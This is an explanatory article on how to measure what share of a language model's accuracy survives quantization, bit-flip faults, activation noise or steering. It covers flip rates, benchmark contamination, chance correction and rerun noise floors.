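# Measuring How Well a Language Model Keeps Its Abilities When Its Internals Are Disturbed

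## What the test measures and how the basic score is computed

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, using billions of stored numbers. Several groups disturb these numbers or the intermediate results computed from them. Engineers store the numbers less precisely so that a model fits on a cheaper chip. Hardware reliability specialists flip single bits to imitate the effect of radiation on electronics. Researchers who study the inner workings of models add noise to the intermediate results, or push them in a chosen direction to change the model's behaviour.

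Researchers who disturb a model's internals need to know how much of its ability remains. They usually test the model on a set of questions, test it again with the disturbance switched on, and report the share of the original accuracy that remains. Many papers call this share robustness. How to interpret it depends on what the researchers disturbed and what they want to conclude.

### The parts of a language model

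Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes in detail. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts multiply vectors by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers each layer computes while processing a text, so they differ from text to text.

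Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, a term for which textbooks cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a disturbance added halfway up the stack reaches every layer above it. Those layers may amplify the disturbance or cancel part of it.

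After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the vector into an output score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The margin is the gap between the preferred answer and the runner-up. When the margin is small, a small disturbance can change the answer.

To write more than one token, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the token at random according to the probabilities, or always take the one with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, use greedy decoding so that the same prompt always yields the same output. Otherwise, two runs could differ even if neither had a fault. Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The researcher compares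 the scores of the letters A to D, or the probabilities of the full answer texts, and counts the option with the highest value as the model's answer.

### Changes inside the model and changes to the prompt

An internal perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to the weights or activations while the input text stays the same. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether a model can detect such changes, uses a prompt that describes sentences altered "not in their words, but in the model's internal processing of them". A typing error or a misleading example in the prompt also alters the activations. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. But such a change comes through the text, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable response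 to a worse question.

The test compares each perturbed run with a clean run, in which the same model answers the same questions without the perturbation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) pairs each perturbed run with a clean run on identical input text. If everything else is also the same, a changed answer must come from the perturbation. Hardware researchers call the clean run the golden run, and papers on compression usually call it the baseline.

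### Four kinds of internal perturbation

Activation noise is the simplest of these disturbances. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) use two forms in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. For Gaussian noise, they add to each activation a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of the curve sets the strength. For dropout, they set each activation to zero with probability p and divide the remaining ones by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. Neither form pushes the model towards any topic or behaviour. The noise lasts only while the researchers apply it, which in this paper is at the tokens of one sentence, and it never changes the weights.

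Quantization stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. *Every Expert Counts* (Saab, 2026) describes a typical method, which divides the largest absolute value among 128 neighbouring weights by 7 to get a step size, then rounds each weight to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.20 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. The change is lasting because the model uses the rounded weights for every later question. It is not random, since rounding the same weights again gives the same errors, and it is not aimed at any particular behaviour. Some schemes also round the activations each time the model computes them.

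In fault injection, software imitates hardware errors by flipping bits, usually at random, though a researcher can also choose which bit to flip. Huang and colleagues separate computation faults, which change an activation just after the chip computes it, from memory faults, which change a stored weight. A computation fault is brief, but any wrong token it produces stays in the text and can lead to more errors later. A memory fault lasts until someone restores the weight. The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768.

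Steering disturbs the model's internals in a chosen direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) starts from pairs of opposed answers, one that shows a behaviour such as flattery and one that does not, and records the residual stream at one layer for both. The steering vector is the average difference between the two recordings. While the model answers, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at that layer. The weights don't change, and the effect lasts as long as the software keeps adding the vector, typically for the whole answer. Because the length of the residual stream vector varies across layers and models, the paper also reports relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer.

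### Retention and flips

The basic score is the same for all four:

retention = accuracy under perturbation / accuracy in the clean run

Different fields have different names for retention, the disturbed model's score divided by the original's. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, call it normalized performance and apply it to hardware faults. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports it in a column headed "Recovery". Saab's 4-bit model answered 70.35% of 12,450 questions correctly and the original answered 70.90%, a retention of 99.23%.

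Papers report the effect of a disturbance either as retention, which is the disturbed accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, or as a loss in percentage points. The same three-point loss gives a retention of 96.25% if the clean accuracy was 80%, but 92.5% if it was 40%. On multiple-choice questions, a model gets some answers right by luck, so chance-corrected retention subtracts the chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing.

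Retention compares only the total number of correct answers in each run, so it doesn't show which answers changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposes also counting flips, which are questions whose answers go from right to wrong or from wrong to right under the perturbation. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the clean run. If it then gets five of those wrong under the perturbation but gets five others right that it previously missed, its total is still 80, but there are ten flips.

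| | Right under perturbation | Wrong under perturbation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the clean run | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong in the clean run | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so retention is 100%. Yet ten answers flipped, a flip rate of 10%, and of the 80 answers that were right to begin with only 75 survived, or 93.75%. In general:

retention = 1 + (gained − lost) / correct in the clean run

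flip rate = (gained + lost) / all questions

Retention depends on the difference between gains and losses, while the flip rate depends on their sum. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the clean run, its retention can be 100% with a flip rate anywhere from zero to 40%. The flip rate reaches 40% if the model gains all 20 questions it had missed and loses 20 others. Dutta and colleagues found that gains and losses do roughly cancel in real compressed models. Retention can also exceed 100%. One 8-bit method in the benchmark with the "Recovery" column reached 101.24% because its average accuracy was slightly higher than the original model's.

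Like accuracy, the flip rate doesn't register when the model changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues exclude these cases partly because users may care less about them, and partly because free-form wrong answers rarely match word for word, which would inflate the count. When they included them for multiple-choice questions, their figures rose by a further 20 to 40%. The model may therefore also have changed its answer on some of the 15 questions in the table that it got wrong both times.

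### Four claims that rest on retained accuracy

Researchers use retained accuracy to support at least four different conclusions, and the 100 questions above serve them very unequally.

The most common claim is that a compressed model can replace the original. Dutta and colleagues argue that a quantized model should be a "drop-in replacement", which imitates the original as closely as possible and need not be more capable. A gained answer then counts as a deviation just as a lost one does, so the score to report is the flip rate or a measure of how much the two models' output probabilities differ. The example model has perfect retention but a flip rate of 10%. A similar pattern appears in predictions of individual tokens. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by an average of 0.43 points on six benchmarks but changed the top-ranked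 next token in 8.3 to 12.7% of cases on three sets of text.

A customer who wants correct answers has no reason to mind a wrong one turning right, and Dutta and colleagues grant that accuracy alone might suffice where the model's actual job closely matches the benchmark. That seems the right limit. Retention can support the claim that the compressed model is about as good at this task, but claiming that users will see the same behaviour requires measuring flips. Saab makes this distinction, calling the 99.23% a high retention result, "not an identity result".

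Average retention is not enough to show that a system tolerates hardware faults, because each trial puts a fault in a random place in the model. An average of 99% can come from many faults that each do slight harm, or from a few that wreck the model among hundreds that do nothing. The useful scores are the share of faults that turn a right answer wrong and the severity of the worst cases. Answers that a fault happens to correct should not offset the ones it corrupts. If each of the 100 questions had been run with one random fault and five of the 80 correct answers had become wrong, the operator would want to know that 6.25% were corrupted. Retention does not show this figure because it combines losses with gains. Both scores describe only what happens once a fault has occurred. Sun and colleagues inject exactly one fault per run, reasoning that several in so short a time are extremely unlikely.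 To estimate the risk in a working data centre, an operator must still multiply the share of harmful faults by how often faults occur.

A steering vector of length zero retains every ability, so perfect retention alone doesn't show that steering is useful. A steering strength is usable only if it changes the intended behaviour and keeps the damage to other abilities within limits. Raj therefore asks for two numbers: the gain in the target behaviour and the loss of accuracy. The loss must fit within a capability budget, which is the largest loss declared acceptable before the test. The budgets are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and a strength passes only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on each of three benchmarks. The 100-question example fails at every budget because, although its measured loss is zero, ten flips in 100 questions give an interval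 from roughly −6 to +6 points. A larger test could show whether the loss is within budget.

The remaining claim comes up when an experiment studies the perturbation itself. Fornasiere and colleagues perturb the model's internals on one of two sentences and ask the model which one was perturbed. A wrong answer could mean that the model cannot detect the perturbation, or that the perturbation has left it unable to answer any question. To tell these apart, they keep the perturbation on and ask simple control questions, such as which sentence is about animals. They discard every perturbation strength at which accuracy on these questions falls below 95%.

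The relevant measure here is plain accuracy on questions that the clean model almost never misses, asked in the same format and under the same perturbation as in the real experiment. A difficult exam is a poor control because wrong answers may reflect missing knowledge. The example model misses 20 questions in its clean run, presumably because it doesn't know the answers, so its 80% could never meet the 95% threshold, however well it reads the questions. Also, a model that lost a third of its score on university-level chemistry under perturbation might still have no trouble with a sentence about dogs.

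## Choosing the test questions, and the problem of memorized answers

How much ability a model seems to keep depends largely on the test questions. A perturbation rarely weakens every skill equally, so a model can keep its whole score on a logic test and lose a third of its score on a mathematics test. Researchers also take most of their questions from benchmarks, which are public question sets with known answers. Some benchmarks have ended up in the text that models learn from, so a model can answer their questions from memory. Recall may survive a perturbation better or worse than the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, and a single retention figure doesn't separate the two.

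### One weight edit, very different losses

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how unevenly a perturbation can affect different tasks. They edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model whose training data is public, to stop it from reciting training text while leaving its other abilities intact. They used loss curvature to choose what to remove.

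Curvature describes how sensitive a model's loss is to a change in its weights. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and training lowers it. Changing many weights slightly, in fixed proportions, moves the model a small step in one direction. That direction has high curvature if the loss rises sharply and is flat if the loss hardly changes.

The study averages curvature over many texts, so a direction that few texts use can score low even if those texts depend on it heavily. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. Merullo and colleagues argue that memorized passages rely on the rarely used directions and general skills on the shared ones. Earlier studies had linked memorization to high curvature, but they measured it one example at a time, so the two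 findings are compatible.

To estimate the averages, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each table of weights, they recorded the vectors going in and the gradients coming back, which show how the loss would respond to a change in the table's output. They then wrote the table W as a sum of simple components:

W = Σ C<sub>ij</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup>

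Here v<sub>j</sub> is a recurring pattern in the inputs, u<sub>i</sub> a recurring pattern in the gradients, and C<sub>ij</sub> the size of the component. The curvature of a component is roughly the strength of its input pattern times the strength of its gradient pattern. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feedforward tables in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32.

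| Task type | Retention | One of the tests | Clean accuracy | Edited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106% | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Open-book questions (source text supplied) | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Closed-book facts (no source text) | 74–86% | PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Memorized text | 3–16% | Passages from the training data | 99.9% | 3.4% |

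For the last row, the model received the first 64 tokens of a training passage and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. The 16% comes from a test in which it had to supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. A researcher who tested the same edited model only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, would report that it had lost a third of its ability, while one who used only Boolean expressions would report an improvement.

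The mathematical loss was narrow. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote identical reasoning and both got 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but the original added these up to 260 and the edited model to 220. Some other pairs of answers differed more. The loss was also narrow on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, where the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

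Merullo and colleagues print a Boolean logic puzzle that only the edited model got right, but its working contains a mistake. Both models evaluated "False or not (True)" as true, although it is false. The edited model reached the right answer because it then joined the two halves of the expression with "and", where the original model used "or". One example can't explain the whole gain in logic, but it is a reason not to read a retention of 106% as better reasoning.

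Common facts were retained better than rare ones. Across 26 kinds of fact, accuracy on the most frequent kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Even so, a test about capital cities will probably show higher retention than one about executives.

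Merullo and colleagues don't establish why arithmetic performance fell so much. The model may have memorized sums, or it may calculate them with precise machinery that it uses for few other tasks. Low retention therefore doesn't prove that the model had been answering from memory.

### Why the order of losses may change

This edit was targeted, so random noise may not produce the same ordering. Merullo and colleagues tried different layers and different amounts of removal, and chose a setting that suppressed recitation while preserving general performance. This choice is part of the reason memorized text came last. The edit also left alone the high-curvature directions, to which the average loss is most sensitive. Random noise in the weights would disturb those directions too, and could damage logic along with everything else.

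The same paper contains a direct check. Its comparison method, BalancedSubnet, learns from examples of memorized text which individual weights to switch off. The two methods did similar damage to the prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity, on which lower is better, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 after the curvature edit and to 23.6 after BalancedSubnet. The pattern of losses was quite different:

| Test | Retention after the curvature edit | Retention after BalancedSubnet |
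|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 83% | 98% |
| TriviaQA, open-book | 95% | 93% |
| GSM8K | 66% | 90% |
| Judging statements about sport | 99% | 79% |

The model did worse on closed-book trivia than on open-book trivia under one method and better under the other. If two edits with the same purpose produce opposite orderings in the same model, there is little reason to expect rounding errors or bit flips to produce the curvature ordering.

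Selection also exaggerates part of the gap. The memorized passages were chosen because the clean model could recite them, so its accuracy started near 100% and had almost no room to rise. On the logic tests, newly right answers could offset newly wrong ones. A fair comparison would use the share of originally correct answers that stay correct on each test. This wouldn't close the gap between 3% and 95%, but it could matter for smaller differences.

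### Memorized text under random noise

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, used untargeted noise. They studied 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion weights and known training data, and sampled 300,000 sequences for each kind of text. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, exactly reproduced the next 32 from the training data, and as unmemorized if none of the 32 matched.

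Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the residual stream after the first layer, at relative strengths of about 0.1 to 0.5. They then compared the attention outputs at each layer with those of the clean run. The noise disrupted the early layers most. In later layers the activations moved back towards their clean values, but less so for memorized sequences than for unmemorized ones.

This result points in the same direction as the curvature study's, and it covers many models and involves no targeted edit. But Chen and colleagues compared activations rather than answers, so they didn't measure retention for either group. Retention would be hard to measure for the unmemorized sequences because, by definition, the models didn't continue them correctly to begin with. The two groups also contained different kinds of text, which may explain part of the difference. Code and other strictly structured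 text made up about three quarters of the memorized sequences in the larger Pythia models.

There is also evidence that disabling parts of a model can hurt fresh questions more than memorized ones. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two artificial tasks, four-digit addition and questions about relationships between people, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" They gave 5% of the training questions wrong answers, which a model can reproduce only by memorizing them. Then they disabled the attention heads (the separate units of an attention part) that mattered most. On the relationship task, this hurt fresh questions badly and memorized ones only mildly. On the addition task, disabling heads that read the leading digits mainly hurt fresh sums, while disabling heads that read the next digits mainly hurt memorized ones.

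Du and colleagues conclude that the models spread each memorized answer over several input tokens and intermediate results, so that losing one left the others usable. They also found that the models still computed the correct answer internally before giving the memorized wrong one. This suggests that answers to leaked benchmark questions could be unusually hard to disrupt. A leaked answer is normally correct, so a model that can also solve the question has two ways to reach it, and a perturbation must block both. However, the models had at most eight layers, and the study could not test this directly because the memorized answers were wrong.

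### How leaked questions bias retention

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, raises clean accuracy by widely varying amounts. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks after extra training that included three copies of each, compared with 42.5% after a similar amount of extra training without the leaked questions.

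Leaked questions bias retention when they lose a different share of their correct answers than fresh questions do. Higher clean accuracy alone does not bias it, because the leaked answers also count in the perturbed run. Suppose half of a test's questions have leaked, and the clean model correctly answers 90% of the leaked half and 60% of the fresh half, or 75% overall.

| | Leaked half | Fresh half | All questions |
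|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Case A: accuracy under perturbation | 85% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Case A: retention | 94% | 67% | 83% |
| Case B: accuracy under perturbation | 45% | 57% | 51% |
| Case B: retention | 50% | 95% | 68% |

In case A, the model loses a third of its performance on fresh questions, but the last column hides this loss because the model still recalls memorized answers. In case B, the model keeps almost all of its performance on fresh questions, but it looks badly damaged in the last column because its recall of memorized answers collapses. Someone who compared the two models using only the last column would choose the wrong one.

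Pooled retention is an average of the two groups' retentions, weighted by each group's share of the correct answers in the clean run. The leaked half supplies 90 of every 150 correct answers, so it has 60% of the weight with only 50% of the questions. The more the leak has raised clean accuracy, the more pooled retention depends on memorized answers.

*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (Zhu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides an extreme example of case B. The team trained a version of Llama 2 7B on data that included half of the GSM8K test questions, repeated five times. It scored 80.0% on those questions but 23.7% on a separate set of new mathematics problems. The team then replaced the activations of about 5,000 neurons, 1.4% of the total, with those of the original model. The score on the leaked questions fell to 30.2%, a retention of 38%, while a version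 that had never seen the questions went from 20.2% to 21.5% under the same treatment. The perturbation mostly removed recall, although the leaked score alone would suggest severe damage to the model's abilities. However, Zhu and colleagues had picked the neurons to produce this effect, and when they replaced 20,000 neurons, both versions began to get worse.

How the damage divides between leaked and fresh questions depends on the perturbation, even when its designers are aiming at memory. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, gave Llama-3 8B further training on ordinary instructions mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each leaked question appeared three times. The model then scored 92.1% on the leaked questions and 66.9% on other MMLU questions that had not been in the mix. A copy without the leak scored 57.6% and 54.9% on the same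 two groups. Chai and colleagues tried several interventions meant to suppress memorized answers, and their accuracies give these retentions for three changes inside the model:

| Intervention | Leaked questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping tokens from reading other tokens in some layers | 76% | 106% |
| Replacing the activations of selected neurons | 75% | 72% |
| Adding a small learned change to the input vectors | 80% | 80% |

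Only the intervention on attention separated memory from skill as its users would hope. Even then, results on the unseen MMLU questions understated the harm, since the same kind of intervention lowered Llama-3's scores by 10 to 16 points on benchmarks that had not leaked into its training data.

The strength of the disturbance also matters. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million weights from scratch. The training data included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. Scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. The team then raised the sampling temperature, which makes the software pick less likely tokens more often. This leaves the model's internals unchanged, but it disturbs recitation in a similar way. Scores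 stayed stable up to a temperature of 0.56. At a temperature of 1, they had fallen by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about two for lightly contaminated ones, which had solved almost nothing to begin with.

If memorized answers respond to internal noise in the same way, a mild test would resemble case A and a stronger one case B. Chai and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the strength of their learned change to Llama-3's input vectors. At the weakest setting, the contaminated model's score on leaked MMLU questions was still 34 points away from that of the copy without the leak, and its score on a benchmark that had not leaked was unchanged. At 100 times that strength, the gap had shrunk to 16.5 points, and the score on the other benchmark had dropped by 4. At 1,000 times, the gap was 3 points and the drop was 10. Recall weakened first, so even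 the milder settings did not resemble case A. But the team had trained this change to suppress memorized answers, and random noise may act differently.

### New and rewritten questions

One way to avoid memorized answers is to write questions that the model hasn't seen. A program can generate unlimited arithmetic problems or puzzles in an invented language, and Merullo and colleagues used both. Generated questions tend to be simple and alike, so high retention on them is weak evidence of high retention on varied work. The questions may also have appeared in the training data. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a large training set probably contains most of them.

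Rewriting existing questions keeps more of their variety and can expose memorized answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, their small models' accuracy fell to 0.04% or less at every level of contamination they compared.

Memorized answers are harder to detect in larger models. The Llama-3 model trained on MMLU questions scored 90.1% on paraphrases of them, almost as much as on the originals, while the copy not trained on them scored 56.5%. *LogitTrace* (2025) notes the same problem with translated questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions may remain in the training data even after exact copies are removed. A paraphrased question should therefore be treated as leaked until there is evidence that the model hasn't memorized its answer.

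Changing a number is a better check, because the memorized answer becomes wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this check on school mathematics problems that three models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, could solve without writing out any reasoning. After the researchers changed one number in each English problem, the models still gave the old answer 27 to 32% of the time, or 16 to 25% when they could write out their reasoning. These are upper limits on memorization, since about 10% of the changes left the correct answer the same.

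If the perturbed model gives the original question's answer to the altered question more often than the clean model did, it is relying more on memory, which ordinary accuracy can't show. The researcher must first check that each edit changes the correct answer and leaves the problem about as hard as before.

### Matched groups of seen and unseen questions

With only a new question set, a researcher can measure how well a model's performance on unseen questions holds up when its internals are disturbed. To measure how much memorized answers distort results on an existing benchmark, the researcher needs two groups of questions that differ only in whether the model has seen them.

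The cleanest way to test whether a perturbation affects memorized answers differently is to leak test questions into the training data on purpose. The researcher splits a benchmark at random, trains one copy of the model on ordinary data plus the first half, and trains a second copy on ordinary data alone. Both copies then answer both halves, with and without the perturbation. Comparing the two halves within the first copy shows whether scores fall more on seen questions than on unseen ones. Comparing the two copies on the first half uses the same questions for both, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Chai and colleagues trained such copies, as did Zhu and colleagues.

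One limitation of this method is that the result applies to the specially trained copy, which may store answers learned in a short round of extra training differently from text in its original training data. Zhu and colleagues also had to assume that the original model was free of contamination, which they couldn't verify.

With a finished model, the researcher must find the two groups among existing questions. If the training data is public, the researcher can sort them with a text search. Otherwise, the researcher might compare questions published before and after the end of the training data. These groups can differ in more than exposure. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists. The seen group might therefore retain more just because its questions are easier, since easier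 questions usually have wider margins.

Matching the groups by difficulty helps, but the tested model's own clean accuracy is the wrong measure of difficulty. A leak raises that accuracy, so the researcher would pair hard leaked questions with easy fresh ones. Other models can supply the difficulty ratings, but *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that this only works if those models weren't trained on the questions. It also notes that most current benchmarks have no comparable set of unseen questions. Choosing a small, informative subset to save computing time can make the problem worse, since what makes a question informative may also affect how likely it was to leak.

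### Open-book versions and separate scores

With TriviaQA, a researcher can ask the same factual questions with a source text (open-book) and without one (closed-book). The curvature edit lowered closed-book accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8%, but open-book accuracy only from 76.0% to 72.0%. The two scores were close before the edit, so a difference in starting level can't explain the gap. The edited model could still understand the questions and give answers in the right form, so most of the closed-book loss must come from failing to retrieve the facts.

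Supplying a text also changes the task, because the input is longer and the model has to find the answer in it. A perturbation may separately disrupt the model's ability to do this, which could explain BalancedSubnet's larger loss on the open-book version. The model may also ignore the text if it has memorized the answer. Supplying the text doesn't always change the result, either. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, for example, the curvature edit changed accuracy by less than one point with or without the relevant fact.

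Each type of task needs its own clean accuracy and retention figures. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, had an average retention of 95% after the curvature edit. But accuracy on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, a retention of 40%, and accuracy on counting objects fell from 62.4% to 39.6%. These losses are not visible in the average, and they matter to anyone who plans to use the edited model for calculations.

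Smaller groups give less certain results. The improvement in Boolean expressions, the largest among the 27 tasks, was 12 more correct answers out of 250. With that many tasks, some scores will rise by luck. It is safer to choose the groups before the test, keep them few, and give each enough questions to detect the smallest loss that would matter.

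## Choosing the baseline

Retention is a ratio, so it depends on the clean score as much as on the perturbed one. To interpret it, a reader also needs to know what score guessing would earn and how many answers change when the clean model is run again. Steering tests also need a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

### The clean score

The clean run has to reflect what the model can do. Huang and colleagues adjusted their prompts for each model and task until the clean accuracy roughly matched the developers' published figures. A confusing prompt would have lowered the clean score, leaving less accuracy for the faults to reduce.

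The clean run must also use the same software as the perturbed run. Quantization tests often break this rule by running the quantized model on one inference engine, the program that executes the model, and the original on another, according to Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. In one test, they used a decision model, which picks one option from a fixed list, with 27 billion weights. The 8-bit version's answers differed from the original's on 39 of 2,400 questions when both ran on the same engine, and on 33 when the original ran on a different engine. Changing the engine had evidently cancelled part of the effect of quantization, but in another test it could just as well add to it.

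### Subtracting the score of guessing

Chance-corrected retention, which leaves out the points that guessing would earn, has this formula:

chance-corrected retention = (A<sub>perturbed</sub> − chance) / (A<sub>clean</sub> − chance)

The formula assumes that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then A = k + (1 − k) × chance, so k = (A − chance) / (1 − chance). Dividing the perturbed k by the clean k cancels 1 − chance and leaves the formula above. Real models often have partial knowledge, such as enough to rule out one option, so the result is only an estimate of the knowledge that survives. For written answers, such as the solution to a word problem, chance is close to zero and the correction has almost no effect.

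The correction can reverse the result of a comparison. The table uses two averages from Huang and colleagues, who flipped one bit in an activation while three models produced the first token of their answers. ARC consists of school science questions, nearly all with four options. In XCOPA, which covers several languages, the model chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event.

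| | ARC | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 25% | 50% |
| Clean accuracy | 76.31% | 55.72% |
| Accuracy with a fault | 73.41% | 54.37% |
| Loss in percentage points | 2.90 | 1.35 |
| Retention | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Chance-corrected retention | 94.3% | 76.4% |

Before the correction, the models seem to keep slightly more of their ability on XCOPA than on ARC, but the corrected scores show that they have lost 5.7% of their ability on ARC and 23.6% on XCOPA.

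The corrected figure for XCOPA is too unreliable to support that conclusion. It is calculated by dividing by the clean models' margin above chance, which is only 5.72 points, so an error of one point in the perturbed accuracy would move it by about 17 points, compared with about 2 points on ARC. The corrected retentions also vary much more between the three models on XCOPA, where they are 90.9% for Phi, 69.6% for Gemma and 48.8% for DeepSeek, than on ARC, where they all lie between 93.8% and 94.8%. Huang and colleagues point out that XCOPA includes languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, on which these models do little better than guessing, and conclude that fault tests are only meaningful when the clean score is good enough.

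So XCOPA can't show whether the faults did much harm, and neither retention figure should count as evidence. A researcher can avoid this by setting a minimum clean score before the test. If the clean model scores at least 20 points above chance, a one-point error in the perturbed accuracy moves the corrected retention by at most 5 points.

The chance score can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If half the correct answers on a four-option test are "A", a damaged model that always answers "A" will score 50%. In that case, it is fairer to subtract the score from always giving the most common correct answer.

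### Percentage points and ratios

Whether to report a loss in percentage points or as a ratio matters most when models start from different levels. The same faults on ARC rank three models differently depending on the measure:

| Model | Clean | With a fault | Loss in points | Retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 62.31% | 59.98% | 2.33 | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Gemma | 81.41% | 78.49% | 2.92 | 96.4% | 94.8% |
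| Phi | 85.20% | 81.76% | 3.44 | 96.0% | 94.3% |

DeepSeek lost the fewest points but has the lowest corrected retention, because it started with fewer points above the baseline. The differences in retention are small and may be noise, but the same reversal could just as easily occur with larger differences.

A loss in percentage points is the number of additional wrong answers to expect per 100 questions. It suits decisions about whether to deploy a particular model, and it is the natural unit for a capability budget. A ratio estimates the share of an ability that remains, so it suits comparisons between models of different strength. Both can make the damage to a very accurate model look small. Phi's wrong answers rose from 14.80% to 18.24%, a relative increase of nearly a quarter, compared with about 6% for DeepSeek. If a paper reports both clean and perturbed accuracies, readers can calculate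 any of these figures.

### The rerun floor

Some answers change even when nobody perturbs the model. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can vary with the engine, the batch size (the number of questions processed together), and the kernel (the low-level routine that carries out a calculation on the chip). The differences are tiny, but they can change an answer with a small margin.

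To measure the rerun floor, a researcher runs the clean model, restarts the software, runs it again on the same questions and counts the answers that differ. The researcher then does the same with the perturbed model, whose floor may be higher. If the batch size or kernel will differ between the clean and perturbed runs, each of these needs its own comparison. Blagojevich and Sunderland did all of this for their two decision models. Their counts, out of 2,400 answers, include cases where one wrong answer replaced another:

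| What changed between the two runs | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the engine llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the engine vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit model | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
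| Quantization to 8 bits, same engine | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits, same engine | 139 | 84–136 |

The kernel can change without anyone noticing. In the version of the software library used, the choice of kernel depended on which other packages the computer could load, and the library didn't report which kernel was running.

The effect of the perturbation is the number of changed answers above the floor. Quantizing the larger model to 4 bits on vLLM changed 136 answers, or 5.67%. Restarting that 4-bit model changed 22, or 0.92%, leaving a difference of 4.75 percentage points. The subtraction is approximate because one answer can be sensitive to both quantization and a restart, so it is best to report all three numbers.

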